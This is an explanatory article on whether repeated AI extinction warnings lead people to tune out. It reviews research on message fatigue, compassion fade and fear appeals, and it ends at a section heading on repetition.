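# Do repeated warnings of AI extinction make people tune out? Apocalypse fatigue and news avoidance

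## What the claim of AI doom fatigue says

AI doom fatigue is the supposed weariness of people who have heard too often that artificial intelligence could kill everyone. Those who believe in it think repeated warnings backfire because people stop listening and end up less worried about AI, or less willing to act, than they were before. Whether this happens is a separate question from whether the danger is real, since people can tire of a true warning and stay interested in a false one for years.

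An extinction warning is a public statement that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all people. Critics usually call a stream of such statements "doom messaging". The warnings rest on two broad kinds of scenario. In one, people use powerful AI to do something catastrophic, such as designing a biological weapon. In the other, AI systems become so capable and independent that nobody can stop them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists both among the things researchers fear, along with AI improving AI faster than anyone can follow.

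### The sentence of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, released the best-known extinction warning on 30 May 2023. In a single sentence, it declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, signed the statement. So did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Bill Gates, a US congressman and the climate writer Bill McKibben. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers confirmed signatories by email or personal contact, and no leader from Meta had signed.

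The famous statement gives no probability, no date and no account of how the deaths would come about, and it offers an ordinary reader nothing to do. Persuasion researchers use the term fear appeal for a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat, and this is about as bare a fear appeal as one could write. The organisers' aims, as the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives them, were also modest. They wanted to make the most severe risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts took them seriously. Critics who call the statement a failure because no mass movement followed are judging it by an aim its organisers had not announced.

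The claim of AI doom fatigue depends on people hearing repeated warnings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least five notable resignations or joint statements over safety by people at leading AI companies since 2023, the latest of which drew more than 100 million views in September 2026. How many of the five were extinction warnings is less clear. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024, in the line Lichtenberg quotes, complained that safety had given way to "shiny products", and a staff letter of July 2026 asked the US government to support ways of pacing AI development. A critic who counts every statement of this sort will find many more warnings than one who counts only statements about everybody dying.

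### Has the public moved on?

The claim of AI doom fatigue is usually based on impressions. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) recalls the open letters and touring scientists of a few years earlier. It says people then began using AI for work, for school and to plan their children's birthday parties, and "we just stopped talking about the end of the world". This describes people moving on, which isn't quite the same as being tired, since people also stop talking about things they have got used to.

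Techdirt's *2024*, a review of that year by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, likewise describes "AI panic" as peaking and then falling. Its evidence is political, namely second thoughts in Europe about the EU's AI Act and the California governor's veto of an AI safety bill. The veto doesn't show that voters were tired of the subject, since a governor can veto a bill for other reasons.

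Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) takes the opposite view. He wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he urges people to say what they believe about the danger "loudly and often". He argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so they tend to dismiss a warning the speaker seems ashamed of and take a plain one seriously. His evidence is mostly praise for the book. Of seven national-security professionals whom the two writers approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares himself asks how filtered this evidence is. It is very filtered for judging fatigue, because people who agree to read a book about extinction are unlikely to be the ones who avoid the subject, and a reader's opinion of one book doesn't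 show how they would react to the tenth such message.

Others who doubt the fatigue claim are less sympathetic to the people giving the warnings. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* argues that AI executives told the public their product could be disastrous and now seem baffled that people believed them. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that frightening stories draw bigger audiences than happy ones, and that companies and commentators have learned to profit from this. If that is right, warnings multiply because people keep listening. Choosing between these impressions requires saying what fatigue would consist of and in what order events would have to happen.

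### The steps in the claim

Spelled out, the claim is a causal chain:

1. The same people meet many extinction warnings.
2. Meeting them makes those people weary.
3. Because they are weary, they avoid the next warning.
4. Because they avoid it, they come to care less about the danger or do less about it.

Any of these can fail while the others hold.

The number of warnings published is a poor guide to how many any one person sees. The day after the May 2023 statement might have been the easiest time to hear a warning, yet CNN complained that news organisations had treated the statement as "just another headline" and that some major ones had no article about it on their homepages, and people who missed it cannot be tired of it. The complaint also hints that newsrooms were tiring of the subject. If editors lose interest before readers do, fewer people will read about extinction risk, even though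 readers have not tired of it.

People may be weary of different things. Message fatigue is being tired of hearing the same kind of message, and researchers measure it by questionnaire. Issue fatigue is weariness with one long-running news topic, which Gurr and Metag (2023) trace to prolonged exposure to news about it. It may leave a person's other news use unchanged. Compassion fatigue is a decline in feeling for those who suffer, which its theorists attribute to repeated exposure to suffering. Apocalypse fatigue, a phrase that a 2009 essay on climate popularised, is the claimed loss of belief, interest or will to act after repeated warnings of catastrophe. A person can have one kind of fatigue about AI without the others. Someone who is sick of hearing about chatbots at work, data centres and cheating in exams has issue fatigue, but extinction warnings may have contributed almost nothing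 to it. Gurr and colleagues (2022) observed that researchers had borrowed the idea of fatigue from work on health messages, advertising and media hypes without thoroughly working out what it meant for political news.

*Revisiting the psychometric properties of the message fatigue scale*, which re-examines the standard questionnaire, treats message fatigue as an aversive state that results from excessive and repeated exposure. This definition already assumes the cause. A questionnaire can establish that people are tired of a message, but whether repetition made them tired is a separate question. Li and Shen (2026), in *On the Impact of Chronic Message Fatigue on Informational and Behavioral Outcomes*, point out that most studies cannot answer it because they surveyed people at a single moment. If weary people avoid AI warnings, they will report having seen few, so a single survey might even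 link fatigue to less exposure.

Weariness need not lead to news avoidance either. News avoidance means deliberately limiting one's exposure to news, and surveys usually measure it by asking people whether they do this. A tired person may keep scrolling past AI stories out of habit. Another may respond with reactance, which is resistance to a message that feels like pressure on one's freedom to decide, and can still read a whole warning because they enjoy disagreeing with it.

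People can also avoid news about AI risk without becoming less concerned or less willing to act. Suppose Ruth, a school secretary, thinks AI may well end in disaster. She has heard this so often that she now switches off the radio when the subject comes up, because it ruins her evening and she learns nothing new. When a colleague passes round a petition for a treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, she signs it immediately. A survey of news avoidance would count her as having tuned out, though her answers to a poll on worry about AI would not have changed. Her brother reads every AI doom story he can find and rather enjoys them, but has never taken any action on the issue.

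### Attention, concern and action

Ruth and her brother are easier to classify if we separate attention, concern and action. Attention is whether people notice the warnings, read them or look for more. Concern is how likely and how bad they think the danger is, and how much it worries them. Action is what they do about it, such as signing a petition, donating, voting, writing to a legislator or going to a meeting. Disengagement means a fall in any one of the three, so nobody can check a claim that the public has "disengaged" unless we know which one is meant.

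In practice, concern about AI does not seem to bring much attention or action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that years of prominent extinction warnings have failed to mobilise the public. It cites several polls in which a roughly steady 60% or so of people were concerned about losing control of AI, while web searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout. People often mean this sort of thing when they talk about doom fatigue. But fatigue is a decline, and neither figure declined. The searches were low from the beginning, so they don't show attention wearing away, and steady concern with little action might have nothing to do with tiredness.

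It might, for instance, come from a lack of efficacy, which is the belief that a response would work (response efficacy) and that one can carry it out (self-efficacy). A voter may doubt that a letter to a legislator would change anything, or may not know what to write. Collective efficacy is the belief that a group, such as a campaign or a country, could do something that would help. Someone without any of these beliefs can hear a single warning, believe it fully and still do nothing.

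### Tired, unconvinced or never reached

Disbelief is easy to mistake for fatigue because the phrase "apocalypse fatigue" covers both and repetition can produce both. In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the villagers stop coming because they found no wolf before and no longer trust the boy. Jones (2026) makes a similar complaint about AI in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, arguing that technology executives have a long record of failed predictions, that they use frightening ones to advertise how powerful their products are, and that the public is growing suspicious. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that critics hear hypocrisy or marketing when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up AI development. Disbelief can also be immediate. The campaign group PauseAI, which wants people to take the risk seriously, expects most of them to dismiss it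 at once, partly because of normalcy bias, the tendency to carry on as usual in a disaster.

Another explanation, from Trippenbach and colleagues, is that people defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. All of this would apply the first time a person heard an extinction warning. Oliver (2026), in *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?*, describes a similar reaction in Londoners who calmly read their books amid constant terrifying claims, because some threats are so large that "we simply act as if they aren't there". But someone watching from across a train carriage couldn't tell whether a reader was recoiling from the subject, was tired of it or had never heard of it.

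The differences show up in a person's history and in how they would respond to one more warning.

| State | Warnings already met | What the person might say | Likely response to one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Many | "Not this again" | Weaker than to the early ones; perhaps stronger after a long break |
| Disbelief | Any number | "It isn't true", or "they're selling something" | Little change without new evidence or a more trusted speaker |
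| Recoil from the subject | One is enough | "I'd rather not think about it" | Much the same as the first time |
| Never reached | None, or nearly none | "Who says so?" | A first reaction, whatever that turns out to be |

One person can be in two of these states at once. A journalist or campaigner would want to know which states their audience is in, because the remedies conflict. Sending fewer warnings might help people who are tired of them, but it would do nothing for people who have never heard one.

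Attention to these warnings can also fall because people have more pressing worries, public discussion shifts to the costs of AI such as power bills, politicians they follow start talking about AI differently, or daily use of a chatbot has made the technology seem ordinary.

The clearest evidence for fatigue would be a decline in the same people's interest over time that was steeper among those who had heard many extinction warnings than among otherwise similar people who had heard few, with weariness appearing before the decline. People saying they are tired of AI doom would be only weak evidence that exposure causes weariness, and wouldn't show that weariness makes them tune out. It would count against fatigue if interest fell just as far among people who had heard hardly any warnings, or if the first warning people heard drew as little interest as the tenth. A huge audience for a new warning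 would count against the claim that the public as a whole has stopped listening. It wouldn't refute the narrower claim that people tune out after repeated warnings, because the new audience may consist largely of people who missed the earlier ones, while those who heard them all have stopped paying attention.

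## Compassion fatigue: do people run out of feeling?

Compassion fatigue is the idea that people have a limited supply of feeling for others and can run out. It began among people whose jobs kept them near suffering all day. If extinction warnings wear people out, they might do so by draining that supply.

### From the hospital ward to the news audience

Carla Joinson wrote about compassion fatigue in a 1992 article on burnout among nurses, and Charles Figley extended the idea to therapists in a 1995 book. Figley also designed a self-test that, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Compassion Fatigue* (2002), measures compassion fatigue, burnout and satisfaction, and can help people decide whether to change jobs. He didn't design it for people who read about suffering in the news.

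The idea of compassion fatigue is blurry even among carers. *Countering Compassion Fatigue*, a review in a nursing journal, treats it as a label for regular second-hand exposure to trauma and says the phenomenon "lacks clarity". The Conversation's *Compassion fatigue* distinguishes it from burnout, which comes from the job itself (paperwork, poor supervision), but lists eleven symptoms that the two share. Cameron and Payne (2011) note in *Escaping Affect* that carers with more people to look after tend to report more compassion fatigue. These carers may also have longer days and more paperwork, so it is hard to say how much of their fatigue is compassion running out.

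Kinnick, Krugman and Cameron (1996), in *Compassion Fatigue*, applied the idea to audiences. They surveyed ordinary adults by telephone to measure desensitisation and emotional burnout about AIDS, homelessness, violent crime and child abuse. They found some compassion fatigue for every issue, though more for some than for others. Like the message fatigue surveys that Li and Shen criticised, their survey questioned people only once, so it can't show that news coverage made anyone weary. In her 1999 book, also called *Compassion Fatigue*, Susan Moeller blamed the way American news organisations covered disease, famine and war. She studied the coverage itself, so her evidence can't show how the same readers' feelings changed after they saw it.

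### Psychic numbing

Robert Jay Lifton, an American psychiatrist, reached the related idea of psychic numbing through his work with survivors of Hiroshima in 1962, which he recalls in *On Becoming Witnessing Professionals* (2020). In a discussion of the war in Ukraine with Carroll, a writer on nuclear weapons, he defined psychic numbing as "a diminished capacity or inclination to feel". Lifton (2025) says that in people who have lived through a trauma, numbing alternates with considerable anxiety, so someone who seems numb may later be frightened again.

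Lifton thinks something similar happens to citizens who have never been near a bomb. Nuclear war is so unlike anything before it that people avoid thinking about it, and he thinks this makes them numb, rather than hearing too many warnings. Governments sometimes encourage the avoidance because they would rather people didn't dwell on the danger. He thinks public silence helps to keep people numb and that protest can make them alert to the danger again. Lifton also told Carroll that nuclear complacency "is never as great as it may appear", because the image of a world-destroying war stays with people and their sense of danger can return quickly. He wants enough pressure to sustain some fear without overwhelming anyone.

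Lifton (1987), in *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction*, describes a 1956 panel that advised the US government on how the public would react to the possibility of annihilation. The panel feared that stressing annihilation would make most people want to avoid nuclear war "no matter what the cost", which is the opposite of numbness. It recommended calm discussion with fewer images of disaster. The panel was guessing, and so was Lifton when he argued in the same essay that the image of nothingness can make the mind rebel and work to prevent it. Psychic numbing is a psychiatrist's interpretation of a whole society, and it is hard to see what would refute it, because calm can be read as numbness and fear as a sign that the numbing has broken.

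### Why large numbers leave people cold

Experimental psychologists have studied numbness on a smaller scale, by changing the number of victims in a story. Slovic (2007), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, starts from the way people perceive light and sound. Perceived strength usually grows more slowly than the real thing, according to a power function:

ψ = Φ^β

Here Φ is the physical magnitude, ψ is how strong it seems, and β is an exponent, typically below one. With an exponent of 0.5, a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. If feeling for victims followed the same curve, 100 deaths would feel ten times as bad as one, and the 88th death would add about a twentieth as much feeling as the first.

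Slovic calls this psychophysical numbing. In one experiment he cites, people said how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were at risk. People who cared only about the number of lives saved would have given the same answer in both cases. The biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi described the same limit when he tried to imagine a nuclear war and was "unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million".

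On a curve like this, feeling grows more slowly as the number of victims rises, but it never falls. Slovic thinks the world's indifference to genocide needs a stronger explanation, a collapse of compassion, in which people feel less for many victims than for one. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) concluded in *Compassion Fade* that the decline starts with the second child. They paid 168 Swedish students 70 kronor each to fill in a survey, then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Students who read about one hungry child gave 24.5 kronor on average, and those who read about two gave 21.5. In another experiment, 107 students considered one, two and eight children while the researchers recorded activity in the cheek muscle used for smiling. Donations fell from 24.9 to 23.4 to 21.3 kronor as the number of children rose, and the muscle activity fell too.

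Västfjäll and colleagues think the feeling that fades is the pleasant one that comes with helping, which makes smiling a relevant measure. Unpleasant feelings tended to rise slightly with the number of children and didn't predict how much students gave.

The loss was also easy to reverse. In a further experiment, students were willing to give 20 kronor to eight unrelated children, but 32.1 kronor when the researchers described the same eight as a family, about as much as they would give to a single child. If eight children had used up the students' compassion, calling them a family shouldn't have made the students willing to give more.

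Västfjäll and colleagues also report a possible effect of repetition. Each of the 107 students saw 24 appeals in three blocks of eight, and both feeling and giving were higher in the earlier blocks. Fatigue could explain this decline, but so could boredom with a laboratory task. A decline within one session is also weak evidence about the effect of warnings that arrive months apart.

### Do people switch the feeling off?

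Cameron and Payne proposed another explanation for the collapse of compassion. Someone who sees eight children in need may expect caring about them to be expensive or overwhelming, and so prevent the feeling. As a first check, they asked 61 students how costly it would be to help children in Darfur, the site of a civil war in Sudan. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.47 for eight children and 3.31 for one.

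Three experiments followed, in which students saw pictures of children from Darfur. Each p-value in the table is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect.

| Experiment | Students | What differed between students | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | One or eight children; whether students expected a request for money | With no request in view, more compassion for eight than for one (p = .05). With a request in view, slightly less for eight (p = .28) |
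| 2 | 60 | One, four or eight children; how well students could control their emotions | Skilled students were less upset when they saw more children (p = .001). Unskilled students showed no clear difference (p = .24) |
| 3 | 112 | One or eight children; instructions to stay detached or to feel freely | In the detached group, distress rose over a minute for one child and stayed flat for eight. In the other group it rose for both |

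In the second and third experiments, the students moved a slider for a minute to show how upset they were. For the eight children, the slider stayed low. It would have risen and then fallen if the students had felt a surge of pity and pushed it down, so Cameron and Payne concluded that people prevent the feeling from developing.

These results are weaker than they look. In the first experiment, the effect of the number of children depended on whether students expected a request (p = .03), as the theory predicts. But the collapse of compassion itself, meaning less feeling for eight children than for one, could easily have been chance. In the third, among students who saw eight children, the instruction to stay detached made no significant difference compared with the instruction to feel (p = .32). Both experiments had only about 30 students per group.

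Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022), in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, repeated the first experiment online with 1,177 American adults, more than the 787 they calculated they would need to detect a small effect. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not the researchers had mentioned a donation, and the study did not find Cameron and Payne's pattern (p = .91).

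Hagman and colleagues also asked people whether they had expected a request for money. A third of those who had read that one was coming said no, and more than half of the others said yes, so the instructions did not reliably control what people expected. But participants who said they had expected a request felt more compassion than those who said they had not, the reverse of what Cameron and Payne's theory implies. The replication did not include Cameron and Payne's second and third experiments, which tested emotional control more directly.

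Slovic and Västfjäll were both on the replication team, and the result also conflicts with their own idea of compassion fade. That idea predicts less feeling for eight children than for one, but nearly 1,200 people reported slightly more. The number of children accounted for only about 2% of the variation in compassion. A small rise in feeling for eight times as many victims fits the flattening curve much better than it fits a collapse.

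Related findings have weakened similarly. The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to help one named person more readily than a group known only through statistics. Slovic illustrates it with an experiment in which people could donate up to $5 to fight hunger in Africa. They gave far more after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, than after reading about millions of hungry people. When they saw both Rokia's story and the statistics, they gave an average of $1.43, not reliably different from the $1.14 they gave after seeing the statistics alone. But Lee and Feeley found only a small average effect in their 2016 meta-analysis of identifiable victim studies, and Maier and colleagues failed to replicate the Rokia experiment in 2023.

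These experiments all concern the number of victims in a message, whereas the claim of AI doom fatigue concerns the number of messages. A charity that writes every week about one hungry child repeats its message without raising the number of victims, while a single headline about a million deaths involves many victims and no repetition. People could be unmoved by the size of a disaster and still react to the tenth warning as they did to the first.

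### When the audience is among the victims

Compassion is a feeling for other people, but the victims of extinction would include the reader and the reader's children, and nobody is suffering from it yet. Findings about charity appeals may therefore not apply to extinction warnings, and they need some checking against research on extinction itself.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports that 78% of 183 Americans called human extinction bad. In a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, people then compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers asked those people whether the step from no catastrophe to 80% was worse than the step from 80% to 100%. Anyone who chooses the second step as worse thinks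 extinction is uniquely bad, since only extinction rules out recovery and a long human future.

Other groups answered the same question about zebras, about a catastrophe that sterilised people instead of killing them, or about humanity but with extra information about the future. The table shows how many people in each group judged the step to 100% to be worse.

| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
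|---|---|---|
| Humans die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| Humans become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| Humans die, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Humans die, and survival would lead to a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people don't find extinction uniquely bad, partly because they feel strongly for the victims and so focus on the immediate deaths. If that is right, people are far from numb about extinction. The zebra result supports this explanation, because people presumably feel less for zebras, and more participants noticed the loss of the species when zebras were the victims. The sterilisation result supports it in Britain, but the American difference narrowly missed significance. Arithmetic could also explain the usual answer, since four times as many people die between no deaths and 80% as between 80% and everyone.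 Either way, the participants judged a hypothetical catastrophe once, which is very different from hearing repeated warnings that a real one may be coming.

People seem to take the possibility of human extinction seriously. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that the median American put the chance of extinction within about a century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. Of the Americans, 92% thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. But when 251 Americans ranked eight issues for society, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

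A low ranking like that could have explanations other than weariness. The median American said extinction would have to be 30% likely before it became society's top priority. Coleman and colleagues collected that answer in July 2022, ten months before the Center for AI Safety's statement, so the warnings that followed the statement can't explain it. The median estimate of the risk was 5% both then and in March 2024, although the two figures come from different people and cover extinction from any cause. Participants also thought that governments could do a lot to reduce the risk (5.78 on a seven-point scale) and that a typical citizen could do much less (3.04). Someone who believes this has a reason to leave the problem to others, even when the warning is new to them.

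Insensitivity to numbers probably carries over to extinction warnings. Coleman and colleagues tried to make the scale sink in by first asking some participants about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million. Those participants then said a 9.5% chance of extinction would be enough to make it the top priority, compared with 20% among the rest. Yet when they weighed extinction against healthcare, education and other issues, they gave it no more priority than the other participants did. Changing "millions" to "eight billion" will therefore probably add little concern. "Everyone" may work better than either, because Slovic found that proportions evoke more feeling than counts. Students in one experiment supported an airport safety measure more strongly when it would save 85% of 150 lives than when it would save 150 lives. Even so, most of Schubert and colleagues' participants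 thought the difference between most people dying and everyone dying was smaller than the difference between no catastrophe and most people dying, unless they were told how good the future could be.

It is less clear that people would suppress their feelings about extinction in the way Cameron and Payne describe. An extinction warning can be unpleasant enough to make someone like Ruth switch off the radio. But the best-known experiment behind the theory failed to replicate, and it tested whether people suppress feelings to avoid a donation rather than to avoid dread. The theory also predicts the wrong timing for fatigue, which should build with repetition. People who stop a feeling before it starts would do so at the first warning, as long as they could see what was coming.

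The findings about individual victims apply poorly to AI extinction, because nobody has died in one and campaigners have no victim like Rokia to put on a leaflet. Västfjäll and colleagues measured a drop in the good feeling people get from helping. That drop can hardly occur when a warning gives people no way to help.

The exhaustion of nurses and therapists, which gave compassion fatigue its name, is the least applicable to warnings of AI extinction. Nurses can wear out from looking after suffering people shift after shift. Someone who hears that AI could kill everyone isn't looking after anybody, and is more likely to feel fear than pity.

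## How frightening and repeated messages can lead to avoidance

A frightening message can make people stop listening the first time they hear it, and even a mild one can if they hear it often enough, as with safety announcements on commuter trains. "Doom fatigue" covers both, because extinction warnings are frightening and some people hear a lot of them. But campaigners who have scared people off need to change the warning's content, while those who have bored people need to repeat it less often or say something new.

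Researchers have mostly studied frightening messages and repeated messages separately. Those who study fear appeals usually show people one message and question them the same day, while those who study repetition have often used messages that aren't frightening, such as an argument for spending more on universities.

### From threat to avoidance

The idea that fear makes people look away dates back to at least 1953, when Janis and Feshbach described three defensive reactions to alarming messages. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises these as avoiding thoughts about the subject, turning on the person giving the warning, and warding off the message by forgetting it, losing interest or denying that the threat matters. People can react to warnings of AI extinction in all three ways. But these reactions don't explain why other people act on an alarming message, for example by getting vaccinated.

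Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, offered an explanation called the extended parallel process model. It starts from an earlier distinction by the psychologist Howard Leventhal between controlling a danger and controlling one's fear of it. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes what happens when someone meets a warning:

1. The person judges the threat, meaning how bad it would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they stop there and the message has no effect.
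2. If the threat seems serious, they judge efficacy, both the response's and their own. If the message doesn't tell them, they rely on past experience and what they already believe.
3. If efficacy outweighs the threat, they try to control the danger by changing their attitudes, plans or behaviour.
4. If the threat outweighs efficacy, they try to control their fear. They may avoid the subject, deny the danger or reject the message as manipulation.

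Perceived threat determines how strongly people respond, and perceived efficacy determines whether they deal with the danger or with their own fear. People reach what Witte calls the critical point when the perceived threat begins to outweigh their perceived efficacy. A scarier message keeps motivating people with high efficacy because they never reach that point, while people with low efficacy reach it almost immediately. For people with moderate efficacy, a scarier message helps until the threat seems insurmountable, and then they give up.

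Witte uses radon to illustrate how a warning can fail at the first step. Radon is a naturally occurring gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988, US officials announced that 80 million households should test for it. The test was simple and cheap, but few people did it, because they didn't think radon was very dangerous or that their own homes had much of it. These beliefs can explain why people ignored the warning even if they weren't tired of hearing it.

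The 1986 Chernobyl accident illustrates the second step. Afterward, European authorities told people that their own reactors were safe. But in a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know about measures to protect the public if one happened. Witte takes this as evidence that people wanted some control over the danger and that the authorities had offered only reassurance.

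A weakness of the model is that it can explain almost any result after the event. If people act, their efficacy must have been high enough, and if they don't, it must have been too low. Witte tried to fix this with a formula that predicts each person's reaction from a questionnaire:

D = z(efficacy) − z(threat)

Each z is the person's score in standard deviations above or below the group average. A positive D should mean that the person will try to control the danger, and a negative D that they will try to control their fear.

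Witte tested the formula in two studies of students who read a message about preventing AIDS. In the first, with 40 students, those with a positive D had more favourable attitudes to condoms (p < .05), but their intentions to use them were not clearly stronger (p = .21). She described the results as preliminary. The formula also has a flaw that matters for using it on an AI audience. Standardising the scores puts the average person at zero, so D compares people with one another and can't show whether anyone's sense of threat exceeds their sense of efficacy. The students in both studies divided roughly in half, 20 to 19 and 78 to 67, but an audience made up entirely of terrified people who felt helpless would divide in about the same way.

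Avoidance is hard to measure. Witte asked students whether their first instinct on reading the message was to think about AIDS or not to think about it, but she admitted that people defending themselves against a threat may not know they are doing it.

### One AI warning, with and without something to do

Suppose Dan, a bus driver, hears a computer scientist on the radio explain that advanced AI could kill everyone on Earth within 20 years. The threat is extreme, and it includes him. If he thinks it is science fiction, he ignores it. If he believes it, he starts to wonder what anyone could do. The scientist hasn't suggested anything, and in Dan's experience big companies do what they like. After just this one warning, he might switch to the football, decide that professors always exaggerate, or get angry about scaremongering. Any of these would make him feel better without reducing the danger.

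In another version, the scientist adds that the legislature will vote next month on a bill requiring independent safety tests for the most powerful AI systems. The scientist says that calls from voters saved a similar bill last year and that a call takes two minutes. Dan now knows he can do something (self-efficacy) and has some reason to think it would affect the vote. For full response efficacy, he also has to believe the tests would make extinction less likely. If he does, Witte would expect him to call rather than change the station.

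That last belief is hard to hold about extinction, because nobody can avoid it alone. Witte's usual examples are condoms and sunscreen, which people can use to protect themselves whatever anyone else does, and her model doesn't treat collective efficacy separately. The Americans Coleman and colleagues surveyed thought governments could do far more about extinction than a typical citizen could. If Dan weighs a two-minute call against the death of everyone, the call may seem too small to help, however convenient it is. But people who think extinction is very unlikely may not feel threatened enough to reach the second step. The model allows for both reactions, so campaigners would need to ask their audience some questions before they could predict which to expect.

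Witte places nuclear accidents and DNA technology among the hazards that people dread and feel unable to control. She did so because her ideas of threat and efficacy closely resembled Slovic's earlier work on dreaded and unfamiliar risks. She didn't ask people how much they thought they could do about each hazard. AI might well belong in the same group.

Protest is hard to classify in the model. Witte treats angry protests by people who live beside a nuclear reactor as reactance, a way of managing fear. But for a group campaigning for an AI treaty, protest may be the action it recommends. Anyone applying the model to an AI warning therefore has to decide beforehand which actions count as following the warning. Ruth, the school secretary, is also hard to classify. Witte found that people who do more to control their fear tend to do less about the danger, but Ruth controls her fear by switching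 off the radio and acts on the danger by signing the petition.

### Do fear appeals backfire?

A warning like the first one Dan heard should do harm if Witte is right, or at least no good. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, tested this by combining 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none at all. The researchers expressed the difference in attitudes, intentions or behaviour as an effect size:

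d = (average of the frightened group − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

A positive d means that the frightened group moved towards what the message recommended. The average effect was modest, with a d of 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). A typical person in the frightened group would therefore be more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group.

Fear appeals that included a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those without one. The effect was therefore smaller without the statement but still positive, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. They also tested whether too much fear does harm, using 21 samples from studies with at least three levels of fear. High fear did about as well as moderate fear (d = −0.05), but the interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so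 a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. These results give little support to either making AI warnings more frightening or blaming frightening warnings for putting the public off.

Individual effects varied widely around these averages, from −1.57, among smokers in a 1966 experiment, to 3.01. A 2009 study by Wong and Cappella fits Witte's model almost perfectly, with no effect among 277 people in the low-efficacy condition (−0.01) and a large one among 278 in the high-efficacy condition (0.81). A smaller study by Wurtele and Maddux doesn't fit it at all, because the message worked slightly better without efficacy statements (1.42) than with both kinds (1.22).

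The main opponents of fear appeals are Peters, Ruiter and Kok. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) reports that the three researchers' 2013 meta-analysis found no clear overall effect on behaviour across eight comparisons (d = 0.11, p = .22). But strong fear appeals changed behaviour more when efficacy was high than when it was low (d = 0.31, from six comparisons). Peters, Ruiter and Kok concluded that communicators shouldn't frighten an audience that lacks efficacy. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, Kok and colleagues argued in 2018 that fear appeals work only in very rare cases and remain popular because people find it intuitive that scaring someone will change them. At least seven published comments followed.

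Supporters of fear appeals reply that the larger collection of studies shows a benefit even without efficacy statements. Bigsby and Albarracín then separated the two kinds of efficacy in 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, counting only intentions and behaviour as outcomes. The overall effect was 0.31, and the table shows how it varied with what the message told people.

| What the message told people | Effect (d) |
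|---|---|
| The response works | 0.35 |
| Nothing about whether the response works | 0.18 |
| You can do it | 0.29 |
| Nothing about whether you can do it | 0.31 |

Telling people that the response works helped, but telling them they could do it made no detectable difference. This suggests that, in the second version of Dan's warning, mentioning the voters who saved last year's bill matters more than mentioning the two-minute call. The result isn't an independent check on Tannenbaum and colleagues, however, because Albarracín worked on both meta-analyses and most of the comparisons in the later one came from the earlier collection. Only one study varied the two kinds of efficacy separately, so comparing them mostly means comparing studies that also differed in other ways.

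Much of the dispute is about which evidence should count. Peters, Ruiter and Kok looked at what people did, which left them with too few studies to rule out a small benefit. Their opponents also count what people say they intend to do, which can differ a lot from what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the articles measured behaviour, and it found no difference in how many people got a tetanus vaccine. The evidence suggests that a single fear appeal doesn't usually make people less persuaded, but there is much less support for the claim that it gets them to act.

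These findings also apply only loosely to AI. About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's collection concerned health. The average effect was 0.55 for cancer but only 0.06 for the environment and society, the category closest to AI extinction. People in an experiment also can't easily avoid the message. In about four-fifths of Tannenbaum and colleagues' samples, people answered the questions on the day they saw the message, so the studies could easily miss anyone who agreed at first but avoided the subject afterward.

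### Repetition helps before it hurts

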